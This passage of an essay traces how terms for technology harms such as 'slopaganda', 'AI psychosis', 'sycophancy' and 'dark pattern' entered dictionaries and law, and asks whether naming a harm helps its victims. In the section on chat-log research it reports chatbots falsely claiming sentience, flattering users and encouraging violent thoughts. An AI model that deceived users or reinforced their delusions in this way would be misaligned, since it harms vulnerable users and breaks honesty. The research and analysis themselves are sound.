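Oxford's announcement dates the modern sense to the end of 2025, when three researchers "introduced the term", and links to their article in a philosophy journal. But Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) had posted *Slopaganda* as a preprint in March of that year, so this sense is at least several months older. They called the word "our neologism", so they presumably hadn't heard of the earlier use.

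Oxford also reports that the word's relative frequency rose by 1,300% in a year, making it fourteen times as common. The increase is less impressive than it sounds because the modern sense was new in 2025, the year used for comparison. By January 2026, the word had appeared in the headline of a Guardian article about AI images posted by the White House.

Unlike deepfakes, slopaganda often doesn't try to look real. Casper Grathwohl, the president of Oxford Languages, gave the example of Canada geese with human hands carrying machine guns across Lake Ontario. Nobody would take that for news footage, but it may still leave a viewer feeling alarmed or amused at a political opponent's expense. Similarly, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, found that people who make political content in India often made their use of AI obvious, partly to reduce the legal risk and partly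 because they wanted to persuade people rather than deceive them.

The armed geese would probably fall outside the EU's definition of a deep fake, for the same reason as the sphinx over the Eiffel Tower. Labeling them as AI-made would not reduce their effect. "Slopaganda" therefore covers a case that "deepfake" misses, although the two overlap when a forged video of a politician is also crude and mass-produced.

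It is less clear that slopaganda changes anyone's mind. Klincewicz and colleagues argue that AI lets propagandists produce more messages, faster, and fit them to each reader. They also rely on the illusory truth effect, the well-established finding that people are more inclined to believe a statement they have seen before. This effect might apply to thousands of AI-written local news stories, but it is harder to apply to the picture of the geese, which contains no statement to believe. The researchers call for more evidence on how repetition combines with other influences.

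Their definition has another weakness. It limits slopaganda to "unwanted" AI content that people spread for political ends, but a politician's supporters may want such content and share it for fun. Oxford replaced "unwanted" with "low-quality", which avoids that problem but would exclude well-made propaganda.

### Laws against slop that do not say "slop"

No law appears to use the word "slop". Bloomberg Government's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* (2026) uses it for the content state legislators are trying to control, but the legislators describe that content by how it was made. The U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Brian Schatz, would require disclosures for "covered AI-generated content". New York's FAIR News Act, which the legislature passed in June 2026 and sent to the governor, would make publishers disclose when AI had "substantially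 composed, authored or otherwise created" a news article, with fines of up to $5,000.

Two days after Senator Patricia Fahy introduced the New York bill, the website National Today reported that it was already law. Straight Arrow's *New York wants cigarette-style labels on AI-generated fake news* describes the site as an AI-slop content farm and says the article's named author was probably not a real person. Fahy said she knew at once that AI had written the article.

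The bill would apply equally to a careful, accurate story that a newspaper produced with AI. Diane Kennedy, who heads the state's news publishers' association, complained that the label would make such a story look untrustworthy. She is right that the bill doesn't distinguish good work from slop. But a law that did would need an official to judge the quality of journalism, which would be much harder to defend under the First Amendment. The label also wouldn't limit quantity, so a site could still publish ten thousand worthless articles a day as long as each carried the correct notice.

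### AI psychosis before and after the headlines

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who also criticised the term "hallucination", hypothesised that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. In 2025 newspapers began to report cases, and "AI psychosis" appeared regularly in headlines. The New York Times documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots within about a year, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, JCOTS. In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included delusions and suicide.

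Delusions about technology are much older than chatbots. A classic 1919 paper described patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, in one case through invisible wires connected to the bed. Later patients believed that websites or satellites were manipulating them. Unlike the imaginary machine, a chatbot can discuss the delusion with the patient, agree with it and add details.

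### Delusions without the rest of psychosis

Clinicians object to the term "AI psychosis" because most reported cases show delusions without the other signs of psychosis. A delusion is a belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence. Psychosis usually means more than that, and can include hallucinations, disorganised thought and speech, and difficulty functioning. A man might become convinced, after three weeks of talking to a chatbot, that he has overturned modern physics. If he hears no voices, speaks coherently and goes to work, "psychosis" suggests a much broader illness than he has shown.

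For this reason Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom rather than a diagnosis. But psychiatrists count delusional disorder among the psychotic disorders even when the patient has few other symptoms, so the objection isn't decisive. Some specialists keep the popular term with a warning. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, a viewpoint article from December 2025, uses it only as a descriptive label, without making a claim about cause. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, use it for cases in which heavy chatbot use occurs alongside "delusional thinking patterns". That description mentions no other symptom of psychosis, which somewhat supports the clinicians' objection.

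The names also differ in what they imply about cause. "AI-induced psychosis" means that the chatbot caused the illness, and many readers will understand "AI psychosis" the same way. "AI-associated delusions" is the most cautious of these names because it means only that the delusions occurred alongside chatbot use, but it is also the name a family is least likely to use.

"Delusional spiral" describes a process in which the user proposes something odd, the chatbot agrees and elaborates, and the user returns with something odder. The term directs attention to the conversation as well as to the patient, so an engineer or a regulator knows where to look. Its weakness is that it implies the exchange made things worse, which is disputed.

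### What the evidence can show about cause

Moore and colleagues obtained the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, a total of 391,562 messages. Some had answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, used the language model Gemini 3 to label the logs, and checked 560 of the labels by hand. Agreement between the model's labels and the researchers' was nearly as high as agreement among the researchers themselves (0.57 against 0.61, on scales where 1 is perfect).

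About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages and showed some sign of sycophancy in more than 80%. One user discussed drugs and supposed discoveries in physics, then tried to found a church and wrote as its prophet. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

The logs are good evidence that the chatbots wrote things bad enough to justify changing the chatbots, but much weaker evidence that the chatbots caused the delusions. The researchers chose logs that showed delusions and had no comparable logs from people who stayed well, so sycophancy may be about as common in ordinary conversations. Declarations of love and claims of sentience were more frequent in long conversations, but Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such messages could be a cause or a result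 of heavy use.

OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show signs of mental health problems, including suicidal intentions. This estimate is useful for planning because even a tiny share of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. ChatGPT had 700 million users in July 2025, according to *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, so one in 10,000 would be 70,000 people. But among any 700 million people, some will develop psychosis without using a chatbot. To show that ChatGPT adds to their number, OpenAI would need to know how many of its users would have become ill anyway.

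Psychiatrists' records have a similar limitation. Olsen and colleagues, whose work Moore and colleagues summarise, searched a large set of case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful part. The notes show that clinicians are seeing such patients, but someone already becoming ill may turn to a chatbot at night because nobody else is awake.

Researchers can test chatbots more easily than patients. *DelusionEval* (2026) had current chatbots continue 589 conversation histories from 18 affected users. The chatbots still behaved in ways typical of delusional spirals, so companies had not solved the problem by August 2026. The test shows how a chatbot responds to someone who is already deluded, but it doesn't show how the delusion began.

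Direct research on people is still scarce. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, also from August 2026, found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users. Better evidence would come from following a large group of people over time and recording who used chatbots heavily before any symptoms began.

### The wording officials chose

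Officials have tended to write about delusions. JCOTS refers to "delusional spirals" and "delusional thinking", and groups them with dependence and self-harm as "emotional and relational harms". The 42 attorneys general complained of "delusional outputs", applying the adjective to the product. That wording avoids diagnosing anyone, but it is odd because a chatbot has no beliefs that could be delusional, at least in the clinical sense.

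JCOTS found little scientific evidence that chatbots' design causes these harms across the population. It still recommended legislation, because some users had suffered extreme harm and companies had not shown enough commitment to preventing it voluntarily. It advised legislators to regulate design features, such as sycophancy and techniques that prolong a conversation. A court could apply such a rule without deciding whether a user had psychosis, a delusion or neither.

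## How long uptake took, and who did the naming

"Deepfake" was in a law 18 months after it was coined, while "bias" took 25 years to reach a law about algorithms. Four of the eight terms appear to be in no law.

In the table, a term's public breakthrough is when general news media began using it. The last two columns include only bills and laws that use the term itself or, for algorithmic bias, the word "bias". A dash means there is no firm date.

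| Term | Coiner and role | Coinage | Public breakthrough | Dictionary entry | First bill | First enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | Friedman and Nissenbaum, academics, defined the concept; the phrase's coiner is unknown | 1996 | May 2016 | — | — | New York City, 2021 |
| Dark pattern | Harry Brignull, designer | July 2010 | Gradual, from September 2010 | — | — | California, November 2020 |
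| Filter bubble | Eli Pariser, campaigner | June 2010 | 2011 | Dictionary.com, undated | US Senate, 2019 | None known |
| Deepfake | A Reddit user who made the videos | December 2017 | March 2018 | Collins, 2019 | US Senate, December 2018 | Texas, June 2019 |
| Hallucination | John Tait, computer scientist | 1982 | January 2023 | Cambridge, 2023 | None known | None known |
| Sycophancy | Ajeya Cotra, AI researcher | September 2021 | April 2025 | — | New York State, January 2026 | New York State, October 2026 |
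| Slop | Internet users | By January 2024 | May 2024 | Cambridge, June 2025 | None known | None known |
| AI psychosis | Unknown; the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard proposed the idea | 2023 (the idea) | 2025 | — | None known | None known |

Pariser coined "filter bubble" before he published his book. Word Spy traces the term to a talk he gave on 3 June 2010, when he was president of the campaign group MoveOn.org. That was five weeks before Brignull's blog post.

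### Working out the lags

Brignull proposed "dark patterns" on 8 July 2010, and Californians voted the term into law ten years and four months later, in November 2020. "Deepfake" took about eighteen months to reach law, from Samantha Cole's report of 11 December 2017 to the Texas law of June 2019. "Sycophancy" took five years and a month, from Cotra's blog post to New York's law.

But hardly anyone outside AI research used "sycophancy" of chatbots before OpenAI began withdrawing its GPT-4o update on 28 April 2025. Governor Hochul signed the New York law exactly eighteen months after that. Measured from the public breakthrough instead of the coinage, the four terms that reached a law look quite different:

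| Term | From coinage to first law | From public breakthrough to first law |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | 25 years | 5 years |
| Dark pattern | 10 years 4 months | About 10 years |
| Sycophancy | 5 years 1 month | 18 months |
| Deepfake | 18 months | 15 months |

With the later starting date, "algorithmic bias" moves from slowest to second slowest, and "sycophancy" becomes almost as fast as "deepfake". The later date is better for judging how quickly legislators respond to a public complaint, and the earlier one for judging how long people may have suffered a harm that specialists could already name.

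The end date also depends on which law is used, and whether its passage or enforcement counts. New York City passed its law on bias audits in 2021 but did not enforce it until July 2023. Someone looking for a law on algorithmic unfairness in general, not just in hiring tools, might choose Colorado's 2024 act, though it used the term "algorithmic discrimination" instead. The legislature has since replaced that act.

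None of these figures measures how long victims waited for protection. The Commission for Racial Equality found St George's guilty of discrimination in 1988, eight years before Friedman and Nissenbaum defined bias in computer systems. California's law on chatbots that flatter children, which doesn't use the word "sycophancy", came seven weeks before New York's.

### When dictionaries add a word

Merriam-Webster enters a word once many writers use it frequently. This normally takes at least a few years, though its editors added "COVID-19" in a special update in March 2020. Merriam-Webster's *We Put a Bunch of New Words in the Dictionary* (2018) says there is "no average speed" for a word's acceptance.

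The date also depends on the dictionary. Collins added "deepfake" in 2019, according to Richardson's *Hopepunk, non-binary and deepfake* (2019), and Merriam-Webster followed in April 2020. The Oxford English Dictionary added it only in March 2023, according to Word Genius' *Expanding the Dictionary* (2023). The lag for this word was therefore about two years or more than five, depending on the dictionary. Such differences are not unusual. Columbia Journalism Review's *Dictionaries recently added more than 1,500 words. Here are some new entries* (2019) found little overlap among the new entries that three large dictionaries announced in spring 2019.

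A word of the year is even weaker evidence, because it doesn't have to be new. Cambridge Dictionary chose "human" for 2026, a word English speakers have used since the 1450s, according to The Korea Times' *Cambridge Dictionary chooses 'human' as word of the year* (2026).

### What linguists know about which words last

The linguist Allan Metcalf proposed the best-known checklist for predicting whether a new word will last in his book *Predicting New Words*. Its five factors form the acronym FUDGE: frequency of use, unobtrusiveness, diversity of users and settings, generation of related words or senses, and endurance of the thing the word refers to. Each factor is scored from 0 to 2, as in the Apgar test for newborns, according to UXmatters' *UX Insights from the Success or Failure of Words* (2021). Planet Word's *Words & Language* says unobtrusiveness is the factor that surprises people,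 because words that are too clever or funny tend to do worse. Organised campaigns to promote a word usually fail because a word needs a wide range of users, though Brignull's campaign for "dark patterns" succeeded.

Diversity has the best evidence behind it. Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2010), in *Niche as a determinant of word fate in online groups*, studied more than a decade of posts in two internet discussion groups, one about hip-hop and one about the Linux operating system. For each word *w* they calculated

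$$D^U_w = \frac{U_w}{\tilde{U}(N_w)}$$

*U* is the number of people who used the word, and *N* is the number of times it appeared. The denominator, *Ũ*, is the number of people who would have used a word appearing *N* times if all the words in the group were shuffled at random. A score of 1 means the word is as widely spread as chance would make it, and a lower score means fewer people account for its use. In the Linux group in early 1998, "thanks" and "redhat" (a brand of Linux) each appeared a little over 4,100 times, but "thanks" scored 1.19 and "redhat" 0.75.

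Words that scored about 1 tended to stay as common or become more common over the next two years, while words that scored about 0.4 tended to decline. Altmann and colleagues did the same calculation for discussion threads to estimate roughly how many topics a word suited. The range of people who used a word best predicted how its frequency would change, followed by the range of topics. How common the word already was mattered much less.

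Names of products and public figures could become more common despite low scores. For example, a few enthusiasts wrote most of the early posts about a new piece of software, but its release gave other people a reason to mention it. Similarly, a linguist in 2010 would have had little reason to expect "hallucination" to catch on as an AI term, but ChatGPT gave the public a use for it.

Slang words also often stay rare for years and then suddenly spread. In *Analyzing lexical emergence in Modern American English online*, Grieve, Nini and Guo searched 8.9 billion words of American tweets from October 2013 to November 2014 for words that were rare at the start and became steadily more common. They discarded names, words from job advertisements and words already in dictionaries, which left 29 words, all of them slang. Several were already years old. Urban Dictionary, for example, had listed "boolin",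 meaning relaxing, since 2005.

Most of the 29 rose faster and faster. Some then levelled off, which makes an S-shaped curve, and others, such as "celfie" for "selfie", fell sharply. The usual explanation for the S is that people pick up a word from those who already use it. If a share *p* of the population uses the word, the chance that a random meeting brings together a user and a non-user is proportional to

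$$p(1-p)$$

This comes to 0.0475 at 5%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 again at 95%. The word spreads slowly at first, about five times faster in the middle, and slowly again at the end. A lag measured from the coinage therefore includes the long early period when almost nobody could have learned the word.

Grieve and colleagues suggest that the uptake curve flattens at a level set by how often people discuss the subject and how many synonyms the word has. For example, people also call sycophancy "glazing".

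### "Slop" and "sycophancy" on Metcalf's scale

Any FUDGE score involves some judgement. These are reasonable ones for "slop" and for "sycophancy" as a fault in chatbots:

| Factor | Slop | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 2: several dictionaries made it their word of 2025 | 1: common in writing about chatbots |
| Unobtrusiveness | 2: a short word that people already knew | 2: an old word in nearly its usual sense |
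| Diversity | 2: forum users, newspapers, business writers | 1: mostly researchers, journalists and officials |
| Generation | 2: "workslop", "slopaganda", "slopper" | 0: "sycophantic" is much older than chatbots |
| Endurance | 1: people may stop remarking on AI content once it is everywhere | 2: the training methods that encourage it are standard |
| Total out of 10 | 9 | 6 |

"Slop" scores higher than "sycophancy" on Metcalf's scale, but "sycophancy" is the one in a statute. Metcalf was predicting which words speakers will keep, and legislators have other needs, so this doesn't count against the scale. Unlike "slop", which is an insult, "sycophancy" describes something a chatbot does. New York's legislators left the word undefined, but a court can look up how researchers measure sycophancy.

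Dictionary editors have meanwhile noticed "glazing", the users' word for the same behaviour. Collins shortlisted it for its word of 2025, according to Down To Earth's *Slop, vibe coding and glazing* (2025), and AARP's *60 Unique New Words and Expressions Added to English Dictionaries* includes "glaze".

The scale is less useful as an explanation because frequency and diversity partly measure success, so a word that has already spread will score well on both. To test the scale properly, a linguist would have to score words soon after they were coined, then wait to see which ones spread.

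### Names that did not catch on

All eight terms caught on, at least with the public, so comparing them with one another cannot show why they did. Finding that all eight were short, for example, would mean little if most forgotten names were short too. Altmann and colleagues noted that nobody knows what share of new words survives.

Someone who has coined one successful word can still fail with others. Gelett Burgess, an American humorist, gave English the word "blurb", but his "bleesh" and "diabob" did not catch on, according to Wonder Book's *Predicting New Words*. In the AI field, the management scholars Timothy Hannigan, Ian McCarthy and André Spicer proposed "botshit" for chatbot falsehoods that people use without checking. The word describes a lawyer who files invented cases better than "hallucination" does, because the fault is the lawyer's, but judges and reporters write about hallucinations.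 "Botshit" is obtrusive because it is a pun and a swear word, and a judge could hardly put it in an order.

Comparing rival names for the same harm is a better test, because the victims and the scandal are the same. "Algorithmic bias" spread much further than Joy Buolamwini's "the coded gaze". "Hallucination" caught on more than "bullshit" or "confabulation", and "dark pattern" is still in use although the person who coined it now prefers "deceptive pattern". In these cases the name that was more familiar or had a head start did better, which fits Metcalf's emphasis on unobtrusive words. "Deepfake" is an exception, since its strangeness seems to have helped.

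This check is only partial, since people only remember rival names that were fairly successful. Most failed names probably never got beyond one conversation or blog post.

### Why some terms reached the law quickly

The closest comparison is between "filter bubble" and "dark pattern", which Pariser and Brignull coined five weeks apart, both while criticising internet companies. "Dark pattern" is now in several laws, while "filter bubble" has been in bills before Congress since 2019. A shopper can screenshot a hidden charge for a regulator to check, but nobody can do the same with the articles a filter left out, and researchers still dispute how much filters narrow what people see.

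A public scandal seems to help a term get into law sooner. "Deepfake" and "sycophancy" each appeared in a law within eighteen months of one. "Dark pattern" had no comparable scandal and took ten years. But the first law on algorithmic bias came five years after *Machine Bias* caused a scandal in 2016.

Legislation moves faster when the public can identify the victims. *California passes first U.S. law regulating AI companion chatbots* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the state's first law on companion chatbots, which Governor Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, followed several teenagers' suicides, including Adam Raine's. Its main provisions concern warnings, breaks and crisis procedures, none of which depends on a name such as "AI psychosis". A death can prompt legislators to act without settling what the harm is called. The best-known early victims of deepfakes were actresses, but the first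 law to use the word protected election candidates.

Existing law can help or hinder a new term. When California's legislators tried to define "excessively sycophantic" answers, they borrowed most of the test from the state's definition of a dark pattern, so the ten years Brignull waited may have saved time for a later term. But legislators don't need a new word where existing law already covers the harm. Judges can fine a lawyer for citing hallucinated cases under rules much older than chatbots, which is probably why statutes rarely use "hallucination".

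Eight cases are too few to separate these causes. Even if only four matter (an identifiable victim, a scandal, a useful existing law and a legislature already interested in AI), each can be present or absent, which makes sixteen combinations. Only four of the eight terms have reached a law. "Sycophancy" had all four advantages.

Recent terms are also bound to look fast, because the only ones with a measurable lag are those that reached the law quickly. If "slop" first appears in a statute in 2034, its lag will be ten years, but for now its lag can't be measured.

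The terms are all English and most of the laws are American. Chinese regulators campaigned against "information cocoons", but English speakers largely chose the name "filter bubble" instead. A study of Chinese terms might therefore rank the two the other way round.

### Who coined the terms

These names came from a designer, a campaigner, several academics and AI researchers, and a man who made abusive videos. A psychiatrist supplied the idea behind "AI psychosis". Unlike the women at Cornell, hardly any of them named a harm they had suffered themselves.

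People with little power do coin words that catch on. Syracuse University's *How New Words Enter Our Language* (2025) gives "slay" and "serve" as examples of how marginalised communities often drive changes in mainstream English. Grieve and colleagues trace "boolin" to members of the Bloods, a street gang, who avoided the letter C because it stood for their rivals, the Crips.

A more likely reason is that many people harmed by these systems could not see what was happening. A rejected job applicant doesn't see the program's other decisions, and a user who enjoys a chatbot's flattery has no complaint. People did name problems they could see on their own screens. "Slop" came from internet users who were tired of it, and "glazing" from ChatGPT users. Both are slang, and neither appears to be in a law.

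Buolamwini is the clearest case of someone naming a harm she had experienced. Although she was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had the skills to test the software, few others adopted her phrase "the coded gaze".

Bereaved parents have had some influence on chatbot laws, but not much on the vocabulary. NZ Herald's *California defies White House with first US law on AI chatbots* reports that Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell killed himself after falling in love with a chatbot character, publicly welcomed California's 2025 law. The state's 2026 law is known as "Adam's Law", according to the National Law Review. The name presumably commemorates a victim, Adam Raine, but it doesn't describe what happened to him.

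Some Colorado parents said that legislators had not listened to them at all about a bill regulating chatbots. The bill, which Governor Polis signed into law in May 2026, requires companies to take reasonable measures against chatbot statements to children that "simulate emotional dependence". Lori and Avery Schott, whose 18-year-old daughter Annalee took her own life after using a chatbot, had written to legislators that it would give parents a "false sense of safety". Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor signs new regulations on AI chatbots for minors* (2026) quotes their complaint that "a chair and a microphone were readily available for Big Tech" while grieving families were excluded.

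## Does naming a harm help the people who suffer it?

The argument that naming a harm helps its victims depends on four claims:

1. Without a shared name for a harm, people fail to recognise or report it.
2. A name lets them compare cases and complain.
3. Complaints bring remedies.
4. The name keeps its meaning as it spreads.

The history of sexual harassment is the usual evidence for this argument, but it supports some of the claims much better than others.

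### Naming, blaming and claiming

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) describes how an injury turns into a dispute. A person first has to perceive that an experience has injured her (naming), then hold someone else responsible (blaming), and then ask them for a remedy (claiming). The injury becomes a dispute if the person she blames refuses all or part of the remedy, or just stalls.

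Asbestos is one of their examples. Shipyard workers who installed insulation once took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when they came to see their condition as a problem. A worker who then held his employer or the insulation's manufacturer responsible had a grievance.

Few injuries become disputes. Most drop out early because people do not notice the injury, blame nobody, or complain only to friends. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that naming was the critical step, because the amount of disputing in a society may depend more on what people perceive as an injury than on what they decide later. They doubted that reforms such as waiving court costs would reduce inequality, since these help people who have already got through the early steps. A right to appeal against an automated decision has the same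 limit, because it doesn't help people who don't know that a computer was involved.

"Naming" in this sense does not require a word. A worker can decide that his breathlessness is an injury without having heard of asbestosis, and a shopper who knows the term "dark pattern" may still think she ticked a box by mistake. A shared word may help more with blaming. Felstiner and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury or to complain about it. The most useful thing about the term "dark pattern" may be that it shifts the blame from the customer to the company that designed the page.

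COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, applies the argument for naming to algorithms and concludes that "you cannot contest what you cannot name". It argues that defendants harmed by a biased risk score suffer a second wrong if they lack concepts such as "machine bias". Its example is ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, without which defendants might have had only a suspicion. But ProPublica mainly gave them evidence. The applicants St George's turned away also lacked evidence rather than a word for what had happened to them.

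### From the speak-out to the Supreme Court

The name "sexual harassment" did help women find one another. Baker describes how Karen Sauvigné, one of the organisers in Ithaca, wrote to women lawyers asking if they had any cases of it. Few replied, but Catharine MacKinnon did, and her 1979 book became the best-known argument that sexual harassment is sex discrimination.

The best evidence that the name "sexual harassment" led to complaints comes from October 1977, when Ms. magazine co-sponsored a speak-out in New York. Television and newspapers covered it, and calls then poured in to the Alliance Against Sexual Coercion, which ran a telephone hotline in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The callers had learned a name for their experience, but many had presumably also just learned that there was somebody to call. In August 1976, over a year before the speak-out, the Alliance had surveyed more than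 200 rape crisis centres and working women's groups. Every one that replied had already received such calls, but none had a programme for dealing with them.

The name played a smaller part in court. Between 1974 and 1976, six federal trial courts considered whether sexual harassment at work violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans sex and race discrimination in employment. Five held that it did not. The exception was *Williams v. Saxbe* in April 1976, in which Judge Charles Richey ruled for Diane Williams, a Justice Department employee. Appeals courts began to side with the women in July 1977, three months before the New York speak-out. The first to win on appeal was Paulette Barnes, who had gone to court before anyone in Ithaca had chosen a name.

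These early claims were mostly about bosses who demanded sex in return for a job or promotion. Women in mining and construction complained instead about co-workers and supervisors who made the workplace hostile. In 1980 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, issued guidelines that covered both.

The U.S. Supreme Court accepted the broader view in *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), eleven years after the Ithaca meeting. Mechelle Vinson testified that her supervisor at a bank, Sidney Taylor, had pressured her into sex 40 or 50 times over several years, fondled her in front of colleagues and raped her. Taylor denied it all. The bank argued that Title VII covered only economic losses, and nobody disputed that Vinson had earned her promotions on merit. The Court held that harassment that creates a hostile or abusive working environment can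 be illegal discrimination even if it costs the employee no money.

The Court based this partly on the EEOC's definition of "sexual harassment", so the name had given officials something to define. But it also relied on older cases about race and national origin. In 1971, four years before the phrase "sexual harassment" appeared, an appeals court had ruled that a Hispanic employee could complain of a workplace "heavily charged with ethnic or racial discrimination".

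### Victims who already have words

Several philosophers object that Miranda Fricker, who made Carmita Wood's case famous, underestimates how well victims understand what is happening to them. Rebecca Mason argues that Fricker mistakes the concepts of the powerful for everyone's. A marginalised group can have good concepts that the dominant vocabulary lacks, and its members can then understand one another but fail to make an official understand them. José Medina also treats the problem as one of communication, in which some listeners may understand the speaker while others do not.

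Some people in dominant positions refuse to acknowledge concepts that come from the experience of people in weaker ones. Gaile Pohlhaus calls this "willful hermeneutical ignorance" in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012). Kristie Dotson calls the resulting wrong "contributory injustice". The listener keeps using inadequate concepts when better ones are available, which prevents the speaker from contributing to shared knowledge.

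A new word can help with a gap but not with a refusal. Wood may have met a refusal, if the unemployment office really did call her reasons "non-compelling". Similarly, a company that hides its cancel button does so knowingly, so explaining dark patterns to it would not help.

Nora Berenstain argues that Fricker's account leaves out Black feminists. Berenstain says that by considering only sex, Fricker obscures how racism and sexism combined and fails to treat women of colour as people who knew what was happening and resisted it.

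Baker's history gives this charge a good deal of support. Three of the six women behind the early federal cases were African American: Barnes, Williams and Margaret Miller. Barnes and Miller initially complained of both race and sex discrimination. Baker argues that the women's knowledge of civil rights law gave them the idea of using racial harassment precedents. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, quoted in The Nation's *Sexual Harassment Law Was Shaped by the Battles of Black Women*, has speculated that "racism may well provide the clarity" to see sexual harassment as discrimination rather than flattery. These women lacked the phrase that the Ithaca group later chose, but they had a related concept that eventually won in court.

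Fricker has a partial reply. In a 2016 essay, quoted in Morgan's *Hermeneutical disarmament* (2024), she distinguished a "radical case", in which someone cannot make full sense of her experience even to herself, from a "more moderate" one, in which she understands it perfectly well but cannot get it across to someone who needs to know. The philosopher Trystan Goetze draws a similar line between cognitive and communicative harms. Barnes seems to fit the moderate case, since she understood enough to sue but did not persuade the first judge.

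This answers Mason and Medina fairly well. It answers Pohlhaus and Dotson less well, because a listener who refuses to understand does not simply lack a concept. A defender could reply to Berenstain that Fricker wanted to illustrate a gap, not write a history of the movement, but the illustration persuades people because they believe it is what happened.

The reply also weakens the claim that people fail to recognise a harm they have no name for. In the moderate case they do recognise it, and a name can help only by making the harm easier to explain to others.

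### Names without remedies

The Supreme Court ruled for Vinson but sent her case back to the trial court. Alexander Street, a publisher of historical documents, lists the limits that the ruling placed on other women. Harassment had to be "severe or pervasive" enough to change the victim's working conditions. Her "sexually provocative speech or dress" was relevant to whether she had welcomed the advances. The Court also declined to set a definite rule for when an employer was liable.

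Vinson never used the bank's complaint procedure because, she testified, she was afraid of Taylor, her supervisor. By her account, the harassment continued until 1977, two years after national newspapers first printed the term "sexual harassment." Even if she knew the term, it would not have protected her from Taylor, who could have her fired.

Other women brought claims and still lost. Pamela Price, a student at Yale, alleged that a professor had offered her an A in exchange for sex and given her a C when she refused. In December 1977 a federal court agreed that such conduct would violate the law against sex discrimination in education, but Price lost at trial. Wisconsin's pioneering 1978 statute applied only to employers who made job benefits depend on consent to "sexual contact or sexual intercourse", so it would probably not have covered the behaviour that Wood described.

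According to Chamallas (1993), in *Writing about Sexual Harassment*, victims of sexual harassment could not seek damages or a jury trial under Title VII until the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also capped the damages. The Act came sixteen years after the speak-out. In 2018 the law professor Vicki Schultz was still arguing, in *Reconceptualizing Sexual Harassment, Again*, that firing individual harassers would not end the problem. She wanted employers to give up arbitrary authority over workers and stop segregating jobs by sex.

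People who suffer a harm can also get a remedy without help from its name. Frieda Myers was a coal miner whose male co-workers stripped her and covered her in grease. In 1977 she won $2,000 from the Peabody Coal Company, along with a promise to protect women from "abuse, insult or injury related to their sex".

Sometimes people recognize a harm only after someone wins a remedy for it. Felstiner and colleagues describe how "a legal victory transformed shame into outrage" after police in Chicago strip-searched a woman during a routine traffic stop. She sued and won damages, then told her story on television, and hundreds of women called the station with similar stories. Amazon's refunds may have had a similar but milder effect, since a customer who receives one learns that her Prime subscription may not have been her own mistake.

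### When a word changes its meaning

The psychologist Nick Haslam uses the term "concept creep" for the way concepts of harm expand. They can expand horizontally, to new kinds of cases. For example, "refugee" now covers people fleeing environmental disasters as well as wars. They can also expand vertically, to milder cases. Haslam's example is "depression", which people now use for ordinary passing sadness. As a result, others may take someone's clinical depression less seriously.

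Morgan defines hermeneutical disarmament as the process by which a change in a word's meaning leaves people less able to understand or communicate something. His main example is "emotional labour", a term the sociologist Arlie Hochschild coined for managing one's own feelings as part of a job, as flight attendants do when they stay friendly to hostile passengers. Workers thanked her for naming what they did for much of the day. Popular writers have since applied the term to housework, childcare and supporting friends.

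Morgan imagines Bella, a worker who deals with customers and has heard "emotional labour" only in its newer sense. Bella thinks of staying friendly as good manners, and when she finds it hard, she concludes that she is unsuited to the job. Because she blames herself, she misses the chance to join her colleagues in asking for recognition and pay. In Felstiner's terms, her grievance disappears at the blaming stage.

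Most changes of meaning do no such damage. Disarmament occurs only if no equally good word remains. "Meat" once meant food in general, and nobody suffered when it narrowed, because English still had "food". Morgan argues that a longer description may not make up for a missing word, because listeners may not give it enough time and other words can lose part of what the original conveyed. A person who has never learned the concept cannot describe it at all.

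Some groups deliberately change a word's meaning. Murray Rothbard, an American defender of private property, wrote with satisfaction that his side had "captured" the word "libertarian", which had meant an anarchist opposed to private property.

"Bias" may have lost some of its force as a name for harm now that the White House uses it to mean ideological slant. Critics of algorithms can still say "discrimination" or "disparate impact", but these are legal terms and less familiar. If a job applicant asks whether a company has checked its hiring software for bias, the company could now truthfully say yes even if it checked only for political slant.

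But a word can still be useful after its meaning changes. The women in Ithaca wanted "sexual harassment" to cover a wide range of behaviour. The early court cases dealt mostly with one part of that range, and miners and construction workers then broadened the legal meaning again. If that meaning had stayed as it was in 1976, Vinson would have had no case. When "marriage" came to include same-sex couples, people who think only heterosexual unions deserve the name lost a convenient word. Morgan himself thinks that loss is a good thing.

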